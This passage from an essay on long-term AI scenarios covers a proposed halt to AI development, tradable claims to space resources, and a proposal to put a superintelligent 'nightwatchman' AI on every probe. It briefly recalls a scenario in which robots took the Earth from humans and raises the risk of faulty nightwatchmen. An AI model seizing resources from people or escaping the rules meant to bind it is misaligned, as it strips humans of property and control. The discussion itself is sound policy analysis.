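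The authors also consider Plan S, a near-total halt to AI development. It would put much less pressure on an enclave's land while it lasted. But *Executive summary* quotes them as saying that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race.

### Who gets the stars

In the scenario's epilogue and a supplement, people receive claims to distant resources in space. They can sell these claims, so those who are already rich could buy up other people's galaxies. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, and releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Such claims would give humans without land something to trade for it, but would also let buyers offer farmers galaxies in exchange for their fields.

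To enforce ownership so far away, the supplement suggests that every probe bound for another star carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea with a nightwatchman that stays stronger than everyone else in the colony, monitors the colony's industry and lets no new probe leave without a copy of itself. The proposal is designed to prevent what happened to Moravec's humans, who lost the Earth because their laws did not follow the robots into space. It would also have to apply inside the solar system, where robot industry goes first in the AI 2040 scenario.

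Forethought acknowledges that a bad set of rules could become permanent and that a flaw shared by every nightwatchman could be disastrous. Using different designs would reduce the danger of a shared flaw but make it more likely that at least one nightwatchman was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code covering property rights, the destruction of the universe and suffering on an astronomical scale.

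That code would forbid a colony from seizing a farm on Earth but would let it buy one. The zoning rule would still keep machines off the land after the sale, as long as human governments chose to keep it.
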